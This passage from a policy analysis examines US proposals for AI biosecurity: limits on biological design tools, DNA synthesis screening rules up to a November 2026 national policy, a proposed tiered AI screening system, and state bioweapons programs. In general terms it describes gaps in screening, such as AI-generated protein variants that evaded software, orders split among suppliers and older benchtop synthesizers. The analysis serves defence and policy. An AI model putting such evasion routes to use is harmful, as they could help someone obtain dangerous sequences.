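Limits on design tools could hurt academic scientists most. They build many of these tools and usually publish them in full, so that others can check and improve them. Rivera warns that most academic groups could not afford to host a tool on their own servers and check every user, and doubts that they are equipped to judge who is trustworthy. Restrictions can hinder science even when the developer is rich, as Google DeepMind's experience with AlphaFold 3 shows. After *Nature* published the paper without the code, a group of researchers protested that even the peer reviewers had not had access to the code, and that a limit of ten submissions a day prevented proper evaluation. They also expected others to waste time rebuilding the tool, as researchers had already done with AlphaFold 2. If outsiders can rebuild a restricted tool, the restriction only delays wider access.

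Both institutes respond with narrow proposals. CSIS would test only the most powerful tools, and CNAS would license only those with potentially catastrophic capabilities. This answers the objection for most laboratories, though not for the few at the frontier. CSIS also advises policymakers to strengthen security through measures no more burdensome than existing ones, but a university laboratory that had to wait for a government test before publishing would face a new burden. CAISI could reduce that burden by paying for the tests and promising results within a fixed number of weeks, but this again depends on funding.

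A related objection is that any restriction would be premature. The Center for Health Security considered the present risks from AI in biology low but expected them to grow, and Rivera argues that nobody has yet defined the threats from design tools well enough to justify limiting access to the tools. Egan and colleagues reply that officials can't wait for complete evidence, because safeguards take time to develop. They add that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. These are good reasons to prepare tests and draft legal powers now, which has few drawbacks, but weaker reasons to use those powers before the tests have found anything. CNAS does not propose using them that early.

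The institutes offer less of a solution to the problem of foreign models. CAISI can test a Chinese model, and CSIS hopes that cooperation with institutes abroad will improve American knowledge of foreign tools and lead to common standards. Neither step prevents anyone from downloading such a model. Withers adds that methods spread as well as weights, noting that Chinese developers had used the published design of Meta's Llama models to train their own to a similar level. American restrictions would therefore delay other countries only where American developers were ahead and had kept both the weights and the methods secret.

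Despite such leaks, restricting open models can be valuable if governments use the delay to improve their defenses. The Center for Data Innovation therefore goes too far in treating the leaks as a reason for no restrictions at all. But the benefit depends on the length of the delay, which neither CNAS nor CSIS estimates.

Neither institute proposes a way to control the models themselves once they are in circulation. CAISI could test what these models can do, and the government could use the results to decide which physical safeguards to strengthen. An attacker with a downloaded design tool would still need someone to make the DNA, and both institutes also recommend changes at that stage.

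## Proposals on screening DNA orders and cloud laboratories

CNAS and CSIS both want stricter checks on companies that make DNA to order. CNAS listed this first among its recommendations in 2024, in a single line, and CSIS made a much more detailed proposal in 2025. The US government has since changed its rules, most recently in November 2026, and federally funded scientists will soon work under a stricter system than the one the institutes criticized.

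### How suppliers check an order

A supplier can compare an order with known pathogens and toxins using the government's free Basic Local Alignment Search Tool (BLAST), which finds the most similar known sequences and calculates whether the similarity could be due to chance. According to Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, if the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier then looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

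A match alone is seldom a reason to refuse an order, because vaccine developers also order pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Federal guidance addresses this overlap with a "best match" rule, under which a supplier flags a sequence if its closest match is a regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. Suppliers still have to use their judgment. A January 2025 report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which CSIS cites, found that some screening tools clear a sequence from a regulated agent unless there is evidence that it is dangerous, while others flag it unless there is evidence that it is harmless. The same order could therefore pass at one company and prompt questions at another.

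Companies organized these checks before the government did. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, industry leaders formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, which they updated in 2017. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", since a company that skips the checks can win orders away from one that performs them.

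### US rules since 2010

| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 health department guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | Suppliers of double-stranded DNA verify customers, compare orders with the regulated lists and keep records for at least eight years |
| 2023 health department guidance | Nobody (voluntary) | The checks extend to all DNA and RNA, to makers of benchtop synthesizers and, when practical, to sequences of concern outside the lists |
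| 2024 White House framework | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients buy from suppliers that declare they follow the framework, which sets October 13, 2026 as the date for screening the wider set of sequences |
| 2026 national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Recipients buy only from certified suppliers, whose screening software NIST has verified |

The regulated lists are the Select Agents and Toxins List and, for international orders, the Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items. In 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services asked suppliers to screen for more than these lists cover. Its guidance, which ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* summarizes, also asks suppliers and customers to verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and keep records of each transfer.

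In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* under President Biden's executive order on AI. The framework aimed to "encourage" suppliers to screen. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists could keep their federal life sciences funding only if they bought synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from companies that complied. A supplier could show that it complied by posting a statement on its website.

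The 2023 guidance defines sequences of concern to include those that "may contribute" to harm, while the 2024 framework covers those "known to contribute" to it. Adamson and Allen note that this small difference could determine which orders a company checks. It matters most for sequences designed with AI, because a sequence nobody has studied could meet the 2023 definition but not the 2024 one.

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted a version within 180 days that covered people and companies without federal funding, and a proposal for legislation if the executive branch lacked the authority. Adamson and Allen published their report that August, just after the first deadline passed without a replacement.

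Eleven days before the October 2026 date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers would have to start catching sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble anything on a government list. The delay left suppliers without the guidance the government had promised on how to do this. OSTP released its replacement three weeks after the date passed.

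### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on November 5. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out its main terms. Recipients of federal life sciences money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more bases with NIST-verified software, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test the software and the suppliers by trying to evade the screening as an attacker would, instead of relying on the companies' own statements.

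A researcher's institution can immediately lose its federal funding over a violation and become ineligible for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027.

This addresses one of CSIS's main complaints, that earlier rules left each company to develop its own practices. But the policy is narrower than Trump's order, because it excludes private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money. CSIS says federally funded customers place most synthesis orders, so the policy should cover most of the market. However, a terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding, and the policy would stop such a buyer only if suppliers screened all their customers. NTI thinks companies that serve both federally funded and private customers may do this, but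 companies with only private customers have little reason to.

It is also uncertain whether NIST can do its part. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the Trump administration had earlier proposed cutting its budget. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, cites Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford. Endy regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, without assured funding.

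Only Congress can require screening for everyone. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes the main proposal, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on January 29, 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen orders and customers, and would have NIST set up a place to test biosecurity tools. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by November 12, when NTI urged their sponsors to combine them and aim for passage early in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

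### Mandatory screening and cloud labs

In November 2023, a working group of CSIS's health-security alliance published *Eight Commonsense Actions on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, which urged the government to require screening of all DNA orders. The group said industry was reportedly asking for this requirement, so that responsible companies would not lose money by screening when their competitors did not. It also suggested tax incentives or payments to offset the cost, especially for companies without government contracts, and an advice center to help suppliers decide about ambiguous orders. As NTI describes it, the November 2026 policy includes neither the financial support nor the advice center.

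Later evidence supports the remark about industry. Gammack asks Congress for enforceable rules, and NTI says that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. The demand has also spread beyond suppliers. Life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June, which calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

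Companies that already screen DNA orders would gain from a rule that imposes the same cost on cheaper rivals. That is a reason to watch who writes the details, even if the rule is a good one. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant for it, among the main policy challenges. An established supplier might accept expensive requirements because a new competitor could not afford them.

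CNAS recommends that the government "further strengthen" screening at "cloud labs and other genetic synthesis providers". This wording groups cloud labs with DNA suppliers, although the two need different checks. DNA suppliers can use software to compare an ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Cloud labs receive instructions for an experiment, and a routine procedure can look much the same whether the purpose is a medicine or a weapon, so they have to depend more on knowing who the customer is and what the work is for.

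The 2023 CSIS paper comes closer to a workable proposal. It would extend the voluntary "know your customer" norm from DNA suppliers to all private biotechnology companies that sell goods or services, including those that make custom molecules, modify strains or perform laboratory work for others. This would cover customers who avoid buying DNA directly and hire someone else to do the work. It would also apply to thousands of ordinary business transactions, and the working group doesn't say how much checking each one needs.

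CNAS says that most cloud labs screen, but neither institute says how many don't or how well the others do it. NTI describes requirements in the November 2026 policy for DNA suppliers and benchtop machines but mentions none for cloud labs. On this evidence, CNAS's recommendation has made considerable progress for DNA suppliers but little for cloud labs. The lack of progress on cloud labs is significant if automation keeps reducing the skill that customers need.

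### The sixty-fourth agent

CSIS's proposal responds to a weakness in screening DNA orders against lists of known threats. The Select Agents and Toxins List has 63 entries, and export-controlled items bring the total to about 150 for international orders. Adamson and Allen argue that this screening works only until a BDT creates a dangerous organism that is not on the lists. A supplier that followed the rules would compare the sequence with its database, find no match and ship the order.

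Screening against a list can miss new agents, but the argument makes this look easier to exploit than it is. The software looks for similarity, so a new agent would have to differ considerably from all 63 listed agents to pass unnoticed, and a slightly modified version of a listed virus would probably still match. Adamson and Allen also concede that designing an organism that different is well beyond today's tools, and the AI-designed bacteriophages do not change this.

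Lists can also fail without AI. A natural pathogen that officials never added, or that scientists have only just discovered, could pass screening as easily as a designed one. In 2018, years before the current design tools existed, the National Academies called overreliance on the Select Agents list a "systemic weakness." The case for screening sequences by what they do is therefore stronger than CSIS's example suggests, because it doesn't depend on a forecast about BDTs.

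Federal agencies have moved in that direction in related areas. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy on high-risk research that replaced a mainly list-based approach with one based on risk. The policy can apply to research on any biological agent if it could produce certain dangerous outcomes. But a DNA supplier that has promised delivery within days may not have time to consider likely results the way a university committee reviewing a research proposal can.

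Adamson and Allen name three obstacles to screening for the wider set of sequences. Government and industry disagree about what counts as a sequence of concern, no standard database exists, and any database would soon fall behind because its compilers depend on published research. Peer review can take months, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to publish their work beforehand. The November 2026 policy deals with the first two obstacles by making NIST responsible for a common list and an algorithm to determine which sequences are of concern. Whether it also deals with the third depends on how well the algorithm handles sequences unlike anything in the literature.

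The best evidence that AI can already weaken screening comes from a study of altered proteins, published as a preprint in December 2024 and later in *Science*. Experts from biotechnology companies and biosecurity organizations used AI tools to generate tens of thousands of variants of harmful proteins and tested whether suppliers' screening software recognized them. Some programs missed many of the variants, and for certain proteins, at least one program missed every variant. After the researchers and developers adjusted the software, detection rose to as much as 97 percent.

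This is a more immediate problem than the 64th organism, because it involves already widely available tools and new versions of known threats. CSIS describes the variants as functionally equivalent to the originals but mentions no laboratory test of whether they worked. The study therefore shows that the software could miss such variants, but provides less evidence of how many usable toxins could have passed through it.

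Developers closed much of the gap by updating existing screening software, which is cheaper and faster than building the national AI system that CSIS proposes. The researchers did not expect such updates to be enough in the long run, because future tools may produce proteins unlike any in nature. Regular testing against new AI designs would show when updates are close to falling short. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to include AI-designed sequences when it tests screening software.

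### CSIS's AI screening system

Adamson and Allen want OSTP and other agencies to plan a standard system in which an AI model examines every order. The model would check whether a sequence matches a regulated agent, whether it matches another known sequence of concern, and whether it would have new harmful functions not recorded in any database. The last check would require a future BDT that can predict from a sequence alone how the resulting organism or protein would behave.

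The model would then place each order in one of four tiers:

- **Low risk:** the sequence does not resemble a known pathogen or toxin, and the supplier logs the order and fills it without delay.
- **Medium risk:** the sequence has some similarity to a known agent, as a weakened virus for a vaccine might, and the supplier may ask for credentials or details of the project.
- **High risk:** the sequence closely resembles a known pathogen, or the model predicts harmful properties, and the customer may need to show credentials or get government approval.
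- **Extreme risk:** the model confidently predicts harm on the scale of a pandemic, and the supplier stops the order and the system alerts the government.

Tiers are a sensible improvement on a simple pass or fail, since most customers would notice no change and a vaccine laboratory would have a clear way to proceed. Setting the boundaries between tiers is the difficult part. The report gives only one number, for the extreme tier, which would apply to predictions made "at an 80 percent CI or higher" (CI means confidence interval).

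That phrase treats a confidence interval as a probability. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an 80 percent interval each time, about 80 percent of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose a model estimates that each person infected with a designed virus would infect 0.4 others, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.5. This prediction meets the 80 percent level but indicates almost no danger, because the outbreak would die out. Raising the level to 95 percent would widen the interval without making the virus more dangerous.

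Adamson and Allen probably mean that the model should stop an order when it assigns at least an 80 percent probability of extreme harm. That rule would make sense, but officials would need to know the probabilities were accurate, meaning that about eight in ten sequences rated at 80 percent were that dangerous. They could hardly check this, because few known agents can cause a pandemic and nobody should build new ones to find out. An 80 percent threshold also seems high for a possible pandemic. A sequence with a 40 percent chance of causing one would not be stopped automatically, although it would presumably fall into the high tier, where the customer might only have to show credentials.

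The model itself would also be dangerous. It could recognize harmful sequences only if its developers trained it on the data that Evo's developers left out, and someone who stole it might use it to improve a weapon. CSIS therefore suggests keeping it on a secure federal server, perhaps at the National Institutes of Health, the Defense Department or the Commerce Department. Suppliers would send sequences over encrypted channels and receive a risk rating, but only authorized officials could access the model. This would protect the model better than giving each supplier a copy, but companies would have to send the government their customers' unpublished designs, and a failure of the server could delay orders across the country.

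As evidence that such a system is possible, CSIS cites Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats (Fun GCAT), a program run from 2017 to 2022 by the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. The program developed software to predict what a DNA sequence does and whether it poses a threat. The agency reported that the software was highly accurate on increasingly difficult tests and did much better than the winners of a related international competition. Unnamed experts told CSIS that biosecurity specialists still consider the program a success.

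The Fun GCAT program supports CSIS's general idea and shows that the government saw the weakness of lists years before chatbots made AI a political issue. It supports the claim that an AI screening tool "has been achieved before" less well. The praise comes largely from the agency that ran the program, and CSIS gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Predicting the function of a sequence that resembles known ones is also easier than recognizing a pandemic virus unlike any other. Adamson and Allen acknowledge that their system needs better models than exist today, which is why they ask only for a plan.

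### False alarms and the cost of a check

Dangerous orders are presumably very rare, so even accurate software would produce mostly false alarms. For example, if suppliers received one million orders, ten of them dangerous, software that detected 97 percent of dangerous orders and wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless ones would flag about 10,000 harmless orders and at most ten dangerous ones. The 97 percent figure is the best result in the altered-protein study, and the other figures in the example are invented.

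On average, the software would catch 9.7 of the ten dangerous orders and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged order in 1,030 would be dangerous. If the software's misses were independent, there would be a 26 percent chance that at least one dangerous order got through.

Whether this many false alarms is tolerable depends on what happens after the software flags an order. If an expert needed an hour to review each one, about five full-time employees could review a year's flagged orders, which the industry as a whole could afford. Automatically halting each order and alerting the government would be much harder to justify, since officials would receive about a thousand false alarms for every real one and might stop taking the alerts seriously. For half the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless orders. CSIS's tiers would help by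 reserving the halt for the most serious predictions, but the report sets no limit on false alarms in any tier.

The new federal policy raises the same problem as CSIS's proposal. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, so NIST's definition of a flagged order will affect investigators' work as well as suppliers' costs.

CSIS takes its estimate of screening costs from a 2024 review by health department officials. Suppliers had told the department that following the 2010 guidance cost about $15 per order, mainly because interpreting the software's matches required someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. That cost had stayed flat while DNA became cheaper. Adamson and Allen consider $15 small because, they write, orders "typically start at tens of thousands of dollars".

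This is hard to reconcile with the report's own statement that DNA costs a few cents per base. An order of 1,000 bases at five cents each would cost $50, so a $15 check would add 30 percent. At three cents per base, it would add 50 percent. The check would add less than 0.1 percent to a $20,000 order, but an order that size would contain 400,000 bases at five cents each. Some customers may place orders that large, but they are a poor guide to what screening costs someone who needs a single gene.

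The correction strengthens the argument for a mandate, because a supplier has a strong reason to skip screening if that lets it undercut rivals by a fifth or more on small orders, but little reason if it saves only 0.1 percent of the price. The correction also makes it harder to describe screening as low-cost, at least for small customers. The $15 figure is an average that companies reported themselves, for narrower checks than the government now wants. CSIS says its system could reduce the burden on industry, but this would be true only if the AI model sent fewer harmless orders to human experts than current software does.

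### Ways around screening

Adamson and Allen concede that their system would cover only commercial suppliers. Benchtop synthesizers let trained users make DNA in their own laboratories instead. In 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, estimated that within two to five years these machines would be able to make sequences as long as the genomes of the smallest viruses.

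The November 2026 policy goes further on this point than CSIS's proposal. Federally funded laboratories may buy only machines that run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the rule applies only to new machines, and that laboratories already have many older ones. According to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but doesn't require them to.

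A buyer could also divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. CSIS found no obvious solution without a heavy burden on legitimate customers, though it hoped a plan for suppliers to share customer data would help. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks buyers could still split orders under the new policy. Direct reporting to federal authorities could help investigators connect suspicious orders placed with different companies, but only if suppliers flag the individual orders.

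Foreign suppliers are harder for Washington to control. CSIS says that US companies dominate the market but that foreign competitors' share is growing, and that customers could order from countries with weaker rules or none. Hopkins is more hopeful, arguing that conditions for access to the US market could lead foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty. This should work for suppliers that want American customers, but companies that sell only elsewhere would have no such incentive. A mandate for the entire US market would give suppliers a stronger reason to screen than a rule tied to federal grants. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

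Adamson and Allen also support the emerging-biotechnology commission's proposal for a single agency to oversee US biosecurity policy, because several agencies now share the work, which leaves gaps in oversight. A single agency could coordinate the rules for suppliers, benchtop machines and cloud labs, but it would have no more authority over foreign companies than the current agencies do.

Gronvall adds that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without ordering it, so screening cannot block every route to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak. Screening offers the least protection against governments, since a state with its own laboratories and synthesis machines does not need to order from a commercial supplier.

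## State biological weapons programs and international dialogue

DNA screening does little to stop governments, so their restraint depends mainly on whether they think a biological weapon would be useful. Drexel and Withers believe most governments currently have good reasons not to launch a large attack, but that AI could weaken those reasons.

### Why states hold back

The argument in the 2024 CNAS report has four steps:

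1. Biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, so a state that uses one puts its own troops and population at risk. This describes existing weapons and involves no forecast about AI.
2. States are therefore unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term. This is a judgment about how governments will behave.
3. AI might allow advanced programs to make weapons that affect only certain genetic groups or places. This is speculative.
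4. A state with such a weapon could sabotage another country's food supply, or cause a health crisis from which that country would be unlikely to recover, without endangering itself. This is also speculative, because it assumes that the targeting works.

Biological weapons risk rebounding on their user mostly when the disease is contagious. Toxins and anthrax do not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker can more easily keep them away from its own population. Imprecision therefore can't be the only reason states have refrained from using them. The food example is less speculative than the genetic one, because an attack on crops or livestock doesn't require a weapon that distinguishes between groups of people.

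Genetic targeting would have to be extremely accurate to remove the risk to the attacker. In a country of 100 million people, a contagious weapon that spared 99 percent would still leave a million vulnerable. Human populations also overlap genetically, and a virus can mutate after its release. A modest improvement in precision would probably not persuade a cautious government to use such a weapon.

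### What the State Department has found

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The U.S. State Department (2025) judges other countries' compliance in an annual report. The April 2025 edition covers 2024 and appears to be the latest one available to the public. Its findings on four countries differ considerably in strength ("BW" stands for biological weapons or biological warfare):

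| Country | Main finding | Statement about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It "maintains an offensive biological warfare program and is in violation of its obligations" | None |
| North Korea | It "has an offensive BW program and is in violation of its obligations" | None |
| Iran | It "has not abandoned its intention" to research and develop biological agents and toxins "for offensive purposes" | None |
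| China | It "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", which "raises concerns regarding its compliance" | It "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work related to BW applications |

CNAS's summary groups all four countries as a source of concern about "potential bioweapons capabilities". That wording is too mild for Russia and North Korea, which the U.S. State Department says have offensive programs. The department believes Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. In 2024, Russia was still renovating a Defense Ministry institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. North Korea can genetically engineer biological products, according to its own State Academy of Sciences and other sources, and could probably deliver agents covertly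 with sprayers or poison pens.

The department finds that Iran could use its legitimate research to produce lethal agents if its leaders demanded it, but the department does not know whether they have ordered officials to keep that option open. Their orders matter because the department defines a state program as an effort that the country's leadership has approved.

The department also says that it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated its old weapons program. It dates that program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, several years after China joined the convention in 1984. Although the main finding uses the past tense, the department writes in its analysis that in 2024 Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin and biotechnology research with possible weapons uses. It does not say that China has an offensive program now.

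The department's only statement about AI concerns what China could probably do. The Washington Times (2025) went further, reporting the statement as a claim that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". The tools in question are publicly available, so the statement gives little reason to think that China has a special advantage. The department's silence about AI in the other three countries doesn't show that they are not using it, because the report is unclassified and says officials may provide more information at a higher classification. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind the findings for the same reason.

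If the findings on Russia and North Korea are correct, both governments maintain biological weapons programs even though the weapons are imprecise. CNAS's argument could still be right about large attacks, because a government may keep a weapon for deterrence, assassination or sabotage without intending to start an epidemic. The argument is less useful for predicting whether states will develop biological weapons.

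### Whether better science leads to more programs

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, weigh scientific advances against other influences on a country's decision to adopt a weapon, such as military usefulness and bureaucratic interests. They conclude that fears of a near-term arms race are overstated. Graham, Keay and colleagues (2026) summarize Cross and Carus's reasons in *Biosecurity 2026*, a bibliography for a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. States have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons, and any association with them is politically damaging. AI can lower some barriers, but the largest practical ones are real-world testing and delivery.

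The precise weapons that CNAS describes would be especially hard to test. A government would want proof that a weapon spared its own people before releasing it, but a design tool can offer only a prediction. Most of the bacteriophages that researchers designed with AI failed, but those researchers could safely test every design. A government could hardly test a weapon on human populations without revealing what it was doing. However, leaders who trusted a faulty prediction might attack anyway.

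The historical part of the case is less convincing. The Soviet Union built an enormous program despite the weapons' doubtful military value and its membership of the convention. Limited usefulness therefore doesn't reliably prevent a program, particularly if powerful institutions want one. Cross and Carus allow for this by including bureaucratic factors, but those factors make it harder to predict what a government will do with better technology. Cross and Carus also accept US concerns about the same four countries, which they treat as persistent problems. They advise concentrating intelligence and defenses on the few states with both the ability and the motive.

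Four months earlier, Cross had taken a more worried view of China in an article with Mauroni. In *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?*, Mauroni and Cross (2025) argue that biotechnology has transformed the threat, while most nations still prepare for an enemy that openly sprays traditional agents over wide areas. They acknowledge, according to Graham and colleagues, that public sources do not prove China has an active offensive program. But China could redirect its extensive dual-use research if its leaders chose, and could quickly mobilize its civilian biotechnology industry. Its nuclear arsenal also makes American threats of retaliation less credible. Mauroni and Cross want the United States to assume that China might use limited or novel biological effects in a regional crisis.

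The two articles are compatible because an arms race would involve many countries, while Mauroni and Cross are concerned with one. Their scenario also shows a gap in CNAS's argument, since a limited attack that temporarily disabled soldiers at a military base could be useful without genetic targeting and might carry little risk for the attacker's population. But Mauroni and Cross base their warning mostly on what China could do, and a large biotechnology industry is poor evidence of an intention to attack.

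These arguments about incentives draw on limited research. NTI, which has published essays on discouraging states from developing biological weapons, calls the discussion "underdeveloped" compared with the literature on nuclear deterrence. Researchers have not tested CNAS's expectation that precision would change governments' behavior, or the opposing view, in the way they have tested LLMs.

### What CSIS leaves out

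The 2025 CSIS paper barely covers current state programs because Adamson and Allen wrote it about terrorism. This omission matters little for their argument about LLMs, since states already have experts, but it matters more for biological design tools because a state laboratory can test many designs and call on specialists when something fails. Such a laboratory is also more likely than a terrorist group to have the equipment for production and delivery. Adamson and Allen's hypothetical flu virus would therefore be easiest for a state to develop.

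Most states would also have strong reasons not to release such a virus. A doomsday cult might not, but it would have much more trouble making one. The risk from design tools therefore depends partly on whether people with fewer reasons for restraint become able to use them. Adamson and Allen could have strengthened their case by explaining how a terrorist group would turn a design into a working weapon, or how it might obtain one from a state.

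The omission also limits what their recommendations can achieve. Testing design tools would help the government understand what a foreign program could do with them, but it would not stop that program. Dealing with states requires intelligence, deterrence, arms control and defenses against an outbreak, and the CSIS paper is not a plan for any of these.

### Accidents and competition with China

CNAS's other concern about states is that competition favors speed over safety. It says other features of China's biotechnology industry add to the risk of damaging accidents. A government could therefore cause an outbreak even if it would never launch a biological attack.

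In a July 2025 report on the origins of COVID-19, Robert Kadlec, a former US health official, makes a similar argument about laboratories that serve military or state priorities. According to Graham and colleagues, he believes work in such laboratories can do strategic harm without an attack, which makes the spread of high-containment laboratories a security problem. Many scientists dispute Kadlec's claim that the pandemic began with a laboratory escape, but the general concern about laboratory safety doesn't depend on that claim.

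The evidence that accidents are more likely in China than elsewhere is still limited, partly because of secrecy. The U.S. State Department says that China's annual declarations under the convention omit research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions. Such an omission doesn't show that the work is unsafe, but it makes safety harder for outsiders to judge. CNAS has a stronger case that secrecy could make an accident more harmful, because other countries would have less time to respond.

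The United States is also competing, and its AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. If speed causes the danger, pressure on Beijing alone will not remove it. Yet none of the five recommendations in CNAS's 2024 report directly addresses laboratory accidents in China or competition between governments. The report does recommend more flexible biodefenses, but these would help only after an outbreak began.

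### The INHR/CNAS dialogue

CNAS can raise such problems with Chinese experts more directly, through a series of unofficial talks it hosts with INHR, an organization registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva. The talks focus mainly on the safety of military AI and bring together retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and people from industry. The participants come from 13 countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The organizers call the dialogue "trilateral" because it has American, Chinese and international sides.

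In May 2024, the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025, its members met experts at an AI summit and a Biological Weapons Convention meeting in Geneva, and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This work resulted in INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* ("AIxBio" means the combination of AI and biology). The document is undated, but it describes meetings throughout 2025, so it dates from the end of that year at the earliest.

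It contains 20 recommendations, which apply to both general AI models and models trained on biological data. They concentrate on harms that could have global consequences. Among the most specific proposals, governments should:

- require regular safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks, and decide what should follow when a model has a dangerous capability
- assess models together with the robots and other tools they work with
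- use harmless substitutes when a laboratory test could create something dangerous
- consider when to restrict open models, including the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data
- establish screening rules for suppliers of DNA and RNA, their customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers
- consider a new source of scientific advice for members of the Biological Weapons Convention
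- share information about threats with one another and name an official contact for AI and biological risks.

Several of these go further than CNAS's 2024 report, which did not propose limits on open weights. The document also suggests considering mandates if competition between companies keeps them from adopting good safety practices voluntarily. It proposes nothing similar for competition between countries, which was half of CNAS's concern about racing. Much of the language is also cautious. For example, it suggests only that governments "consider" restrictions on open models, which they could do without adopting any.

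Fifteen organizations endorsed the recommendations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Participants acted as individuals, and INHR/CNAS state that the recommendations "do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants". CNAS experts helped draft the text, but CNAS did not endorse the text because it does not take institutional positions. The document is evidence that some Chinese and American specialists can agree on a list of measures, but it binds neither government.

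No Russian organization is among the endorsers, although Russians took part in the wider dialogue. The list of participating countries does not include North Korea or Iran. In any case, the recommendations would do more to address terrorism and careless development than secret state programs. They include scientific advice and information sharing, but not inspections of military laboratories.

Preventing terrorism may be the easiest subject for cooperation. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that no state benefits from the unchecked spread of open models that could help build biological weapons. He wants the United States to be willing to exchange intelligence about these models with China. Each government would have to decide how much it could reveal without helping the other's military, which is especially hard when the information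 describes how a model could be misused.

Formal diplomacy has made little progress on checking what states do. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that procedural deadlock largely defined the treaty members' 2025 meeting. A working group of member states has been examining ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification, and its ninth session was scheduled for August 2026, according to CBW Events. The United States has also invited countries to join an initiative that would use AI to help monitor compliance. AI might help inspectors sort through scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, but the same research can be used to develop a vaccine or a weapon. The U.S. State Department still finds it difficult to distinguish Iran's permitted work from work the convention would prohibit.

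## The CSIS health-security group's reports of 2023 and 2026

CSIS's Bipartisan Alliance for Global Health Security, the public health group whose work Morrison directs, concentrates on preparing for outbreaks, whatever their source. Governments can do this even when they can't verify each other's biological programs. In its reports of November 2023 and February 2026, the group treats AI as one of several influences on biological risk, alongside natural outbreaks and the spread of high-containment laboratories.

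### Eight actions from 2023

Between July and early October 2023, an alliance working group held five meetings, including sessions with US officials, industry experts and international organizations. The resulting report came out on November 21, according to NTI, about three weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI. In it, CSIS asks the US government to:

1. Finish updating and merging two research policies by Congress's deadline of the end of 2023. One covers work that could make pathogens more dangerous, and the other covers work that people could misuse.
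2. Designate a White House lead on biosafety and biosecurity.
3. Require screening of all DNA orders and extend customer checks to other biotechnology companies.
4. Include money for safety and security in every federal grant for research on potential pandemic pathogens.
5. Press much harder for laboratory safety abroad, including in talks with China.
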